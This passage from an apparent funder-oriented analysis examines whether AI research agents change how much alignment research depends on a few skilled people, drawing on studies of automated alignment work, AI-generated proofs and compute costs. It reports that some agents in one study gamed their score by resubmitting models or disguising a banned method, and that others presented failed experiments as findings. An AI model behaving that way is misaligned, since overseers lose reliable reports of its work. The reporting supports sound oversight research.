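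ARC's work on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights does fairly well on the first two of these. It could succeed even where disasters are too rare for testing to find, a situation in which many of the experimental agendas would fail, and developers could use its estimates in training. It is still uncertain whether the estimates can work for the largest models, and a funder should ask for evidence on this. Rebuilding the group would probably be slow, since few people know both the mathematics and the safety problem. Arb Research estimates that at most ten people work on the agenda, and a funder who could choose freely might well want more.

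By contrast, 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering networks. That agenda may be just as valuable, but if ten of them left, others would still be working from its assumptions, and the field could probably find ten capable replacements fairly quickly. A funder should judge those ten on what they produce, with no extra credit for diversity.

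## Will AI research agents make researchers' skills matter less?

So far, replacing a researcher has meant finding or training another person. AI companies now use research agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps with limited human help. Agents could make differences in skill matter less by supplying skills that a researcher lacks, so that a theorist can run experiments and an engineer can check proofs. Or they could take over the tasks that many people can do, which would make differences matter more because success would depend on judgement that few people have.

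Both can happen at once. Suppose a project needs execution, such as writing code and running experiments, and judgement, such as choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the results. Suppose also that agents make execution ten times faster but don't help with judgement. The figures below are in days.

| Researcher | Execution | Judgement | Total without agents | Total with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
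| Experienced engineer | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Theorist who codes slowly | 16 | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Engineer with weaker judgement | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4.8 |

Agents reduce how much longer the theorist takes than the experienced engineer from 80% to 29%, but they widen the gap between the two engineers from 20% to 71%. Poor judgement can also make results wrong instead of late, so measuring that second gap in days may understate it.

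### Can agents supply a missing skill?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. AI classifiers judged each user's occupation, how well they understood the task and whether they succeeded, based on the transcripts. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success (one backed by evidence such as passing tests) 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

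Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code. Novices at a task had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of it. Going from intermediate to expert added little. A mathematician who wants to switch to interpretability might therefore be able to direct useful experiments without becoming an expert in the subject or much of a programmer.

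But the classifiers rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more knowledgeable. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, and probably few of these users were doing alignment research.

The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 saw a bigger advantage for experienced programmers. They said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agent wrote and ended up with tangled code that someone had to rewrite.

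Both findings could be right. Code from a session can pass every test and still cause trouble months later, when someone tries to build on it. That matters a lot to a company building a safety method into a product, but hardly at all to a theorist who wants one quick experiment.

These employers also expected less demand for junior researchers to carry out research and more demand for Connectors. If they are right, the field may lose one of the ways people acquire judgement. Ethan Perez seems to have developed research taste by running experiments, and junior researchers who leave the experiments to agents may not develop it that way.

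### When a computer can score the work

Agents have done best on problems with a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small language model, tried them and read one another's results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could keep working for up to 48 hours.

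Their best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The participants couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck.

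Another of their experiments is more informative about human judgement. It compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's sense of where to start added no measurable benefit. Agents in both groups still relied on human work, because they had read the same earlier research.

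### When nobody can write down the score

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers, one of them about controlling the personas that language models adopt. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the results.

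The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and came up with hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, then presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers had already raised many of the authors' criticisms, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

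Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways. They plan to try newer models.

An earlier project at Anthropic, in which agents worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, falls between these two studies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models Anthropic uses in its products.

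### What the AI companies report

The companies' own figures suggest a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

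Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based this estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Most of this work isn't about safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, so safety's true shares may be higher.

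Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and METR's own research had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

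### Can agents do the theorists' work?

Few people in alignment can prove theorems, so agents could make a large difference in that work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. All ten results came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and Quartz (2026) reported that none had gaps.

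OpenAI's much larger release in October was less reliable. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

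Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions someone has entered, but not that they are the right ones. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that its Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, but a reader who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would have been relying on a proof the computer hadn't checked.

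In alignment, choosing the definitions is often the hard part. An agent might prove that a system with certain preferences never resists being switched off, but somebody would still have to decide whether a useful system could have those preferences, and whether "resists" covers everything people should worry about. The number theorist Frank Calegari similarly thinks that in mathematics, choosing worthwhile problems may come to matter more than producing proofs, and that AI rewards breadth by making it easier to try new directions (news.at's *Mathematik und KI*). If so, a theorist who is good at finding the right question will become more valuable, while one who is mainly good at long calculations may not.

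### What this does to concentration

Agents run on computing power, which is much easier to move than people. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, and work on other models grew enough to make up about 85% of the loss. By contrast, Myers found that it takes a lot of money to move NIH scientists even a short way from their previous work. OpenAI's example only covers model training at one company, so it doesn't show that agents are equally good at every agenda.

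Agents can expand an agenda fastest when a computer can check the results, because they can then try hundreds of approaches and keep the ones that work. The table gives a rough judgement of how far computers can check results on five agendas.

| Agenda | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Whether a model misbehaves less on a test | Whether the test measures the behaviour that matters |
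| Interpretability | Whether a probe detects lies in new examples | Whether dangerous lies would look like those examples |
| Heuristic explanations | Whether a proof is valid, or an estimate matches sampling | Whether to trust estimates of events too rare to sample |
| Corrigibility | Whether a theorem follows from its definitions | Whether the definitions describe a system people could correct |
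| Governance | Very little | Whether a rule would work and who would support it |

Some theoretical work may therefore be easier to expand with agents than some experimental work. A funder with a precise mathematical conjecture could assign agents to it immediately, but an engineer who doesn't know what a dangerous lie would look like has no well-defined task to give them.

How agents affect where people should work depends on how many useful problems an agenda has. If agents multiply everyone's output on A by five and don't help with B, the mathematician's output on A rises from 2 to 10, and her threshold falls from 4.5 to 0.9. If a unit of A is still worth three units of B, all four researchers should now work on A.

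But agents could also use up the best opportunities. If the first 50 units of A are worth 3 each and any more are worth nothing, the engineer can now supply all 50 alone. The other three should then work on B, which brings the total to 168, compared with 150 if everyone worked on A. A funder in this position should concentrate agents on A and move most of the people elsewhere, preferably to work that agents do badly.

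Agents may also make work within an agenda more alike. When Chen and colleagues asked their agents to reduce sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods took the same basic approach, which already dominated the literature. But in two extra runs, the researchers accepted only proposals that another AI system rated as novel enough, and the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. One of the two winning methods did much better in an open-ended test of behaviour, while the other did worse.

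Agents risk drawing the field towards whatever it can already measure. Some kinds of misbehaviour have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. People may also be poor at checking work that has no clear score. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research on such problems can be dangerous because people may miss the errors.

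Even with a clear score, some agents cheated. The monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result. In some of the others, they tried to disguise a banned method.

### Will computing power and human review become the limits?

An agent in the study by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while the human researchers received $150. But people who use agents heavily run many at once. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000, which comes to $1.75 million over 250 working days. Open Philanthropy spent an estimated $12 million or so on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, which would have paid for roughly seven people's computing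 at that rate.

Labs can buy more computing power, but they can't quickly hire more people who are able to judge the results. Claude now writes so much of Anthropic's code that checking it has already become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of them.

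Mathematicians have the same problem. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting one proof found by an AI model. If the dozen alignment theorists in the 2025 headcount worked in pairs at that speed for 200 days a year, they could get through 120 proofs a year. At that rate, the 372 groups of related results in OpenAI's October release would take them about three years. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help (CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*), in a proof of roughly 250,000 pages that would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

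AI can take over some of the checking. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) compares mathematics papers posted online before August 2026 with papers from August and September. A search for counterexamples found major errors in about 6% of the older papers and 1.5% of the newer ones. Many mathematicians now check their drafts with an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop, but the newer sample had only 137 papers and may have differed in other ways.

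It is harder to tell whether AI can judge which research is worth doing. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI system reviewed each of the agents' drafts and never accepted one. It may have recognised bad work, or it may reject everything.

People who can review agents' work are often the senior researchers that organisations need as mentors, so checking an agent's experiments leaves them less time to supervise newcomers. The agent will usually produce more this month, but a newcomer may be able to review other people's work in a few years. If every organisation chooses agents over newcomers, the shortage of reviewers will get worse.

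That matters less if agents soon acquire good judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and had its models suggest what to do next. Another model, which was shown how the work turned out, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had made a poor decision, so the test doesn't show that its models have better judgement overall, but their judgement does seem to be improving.

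If AI research agents keep improving, even conceptual agendas could come to depend less on a few people. A funder would still need some reason to trust the agents' judgement before moving those people elsewhere. There is no score for answers to questions such as what it means for an AI system to be corrigible, so for now the funder would have to ask the same few people.
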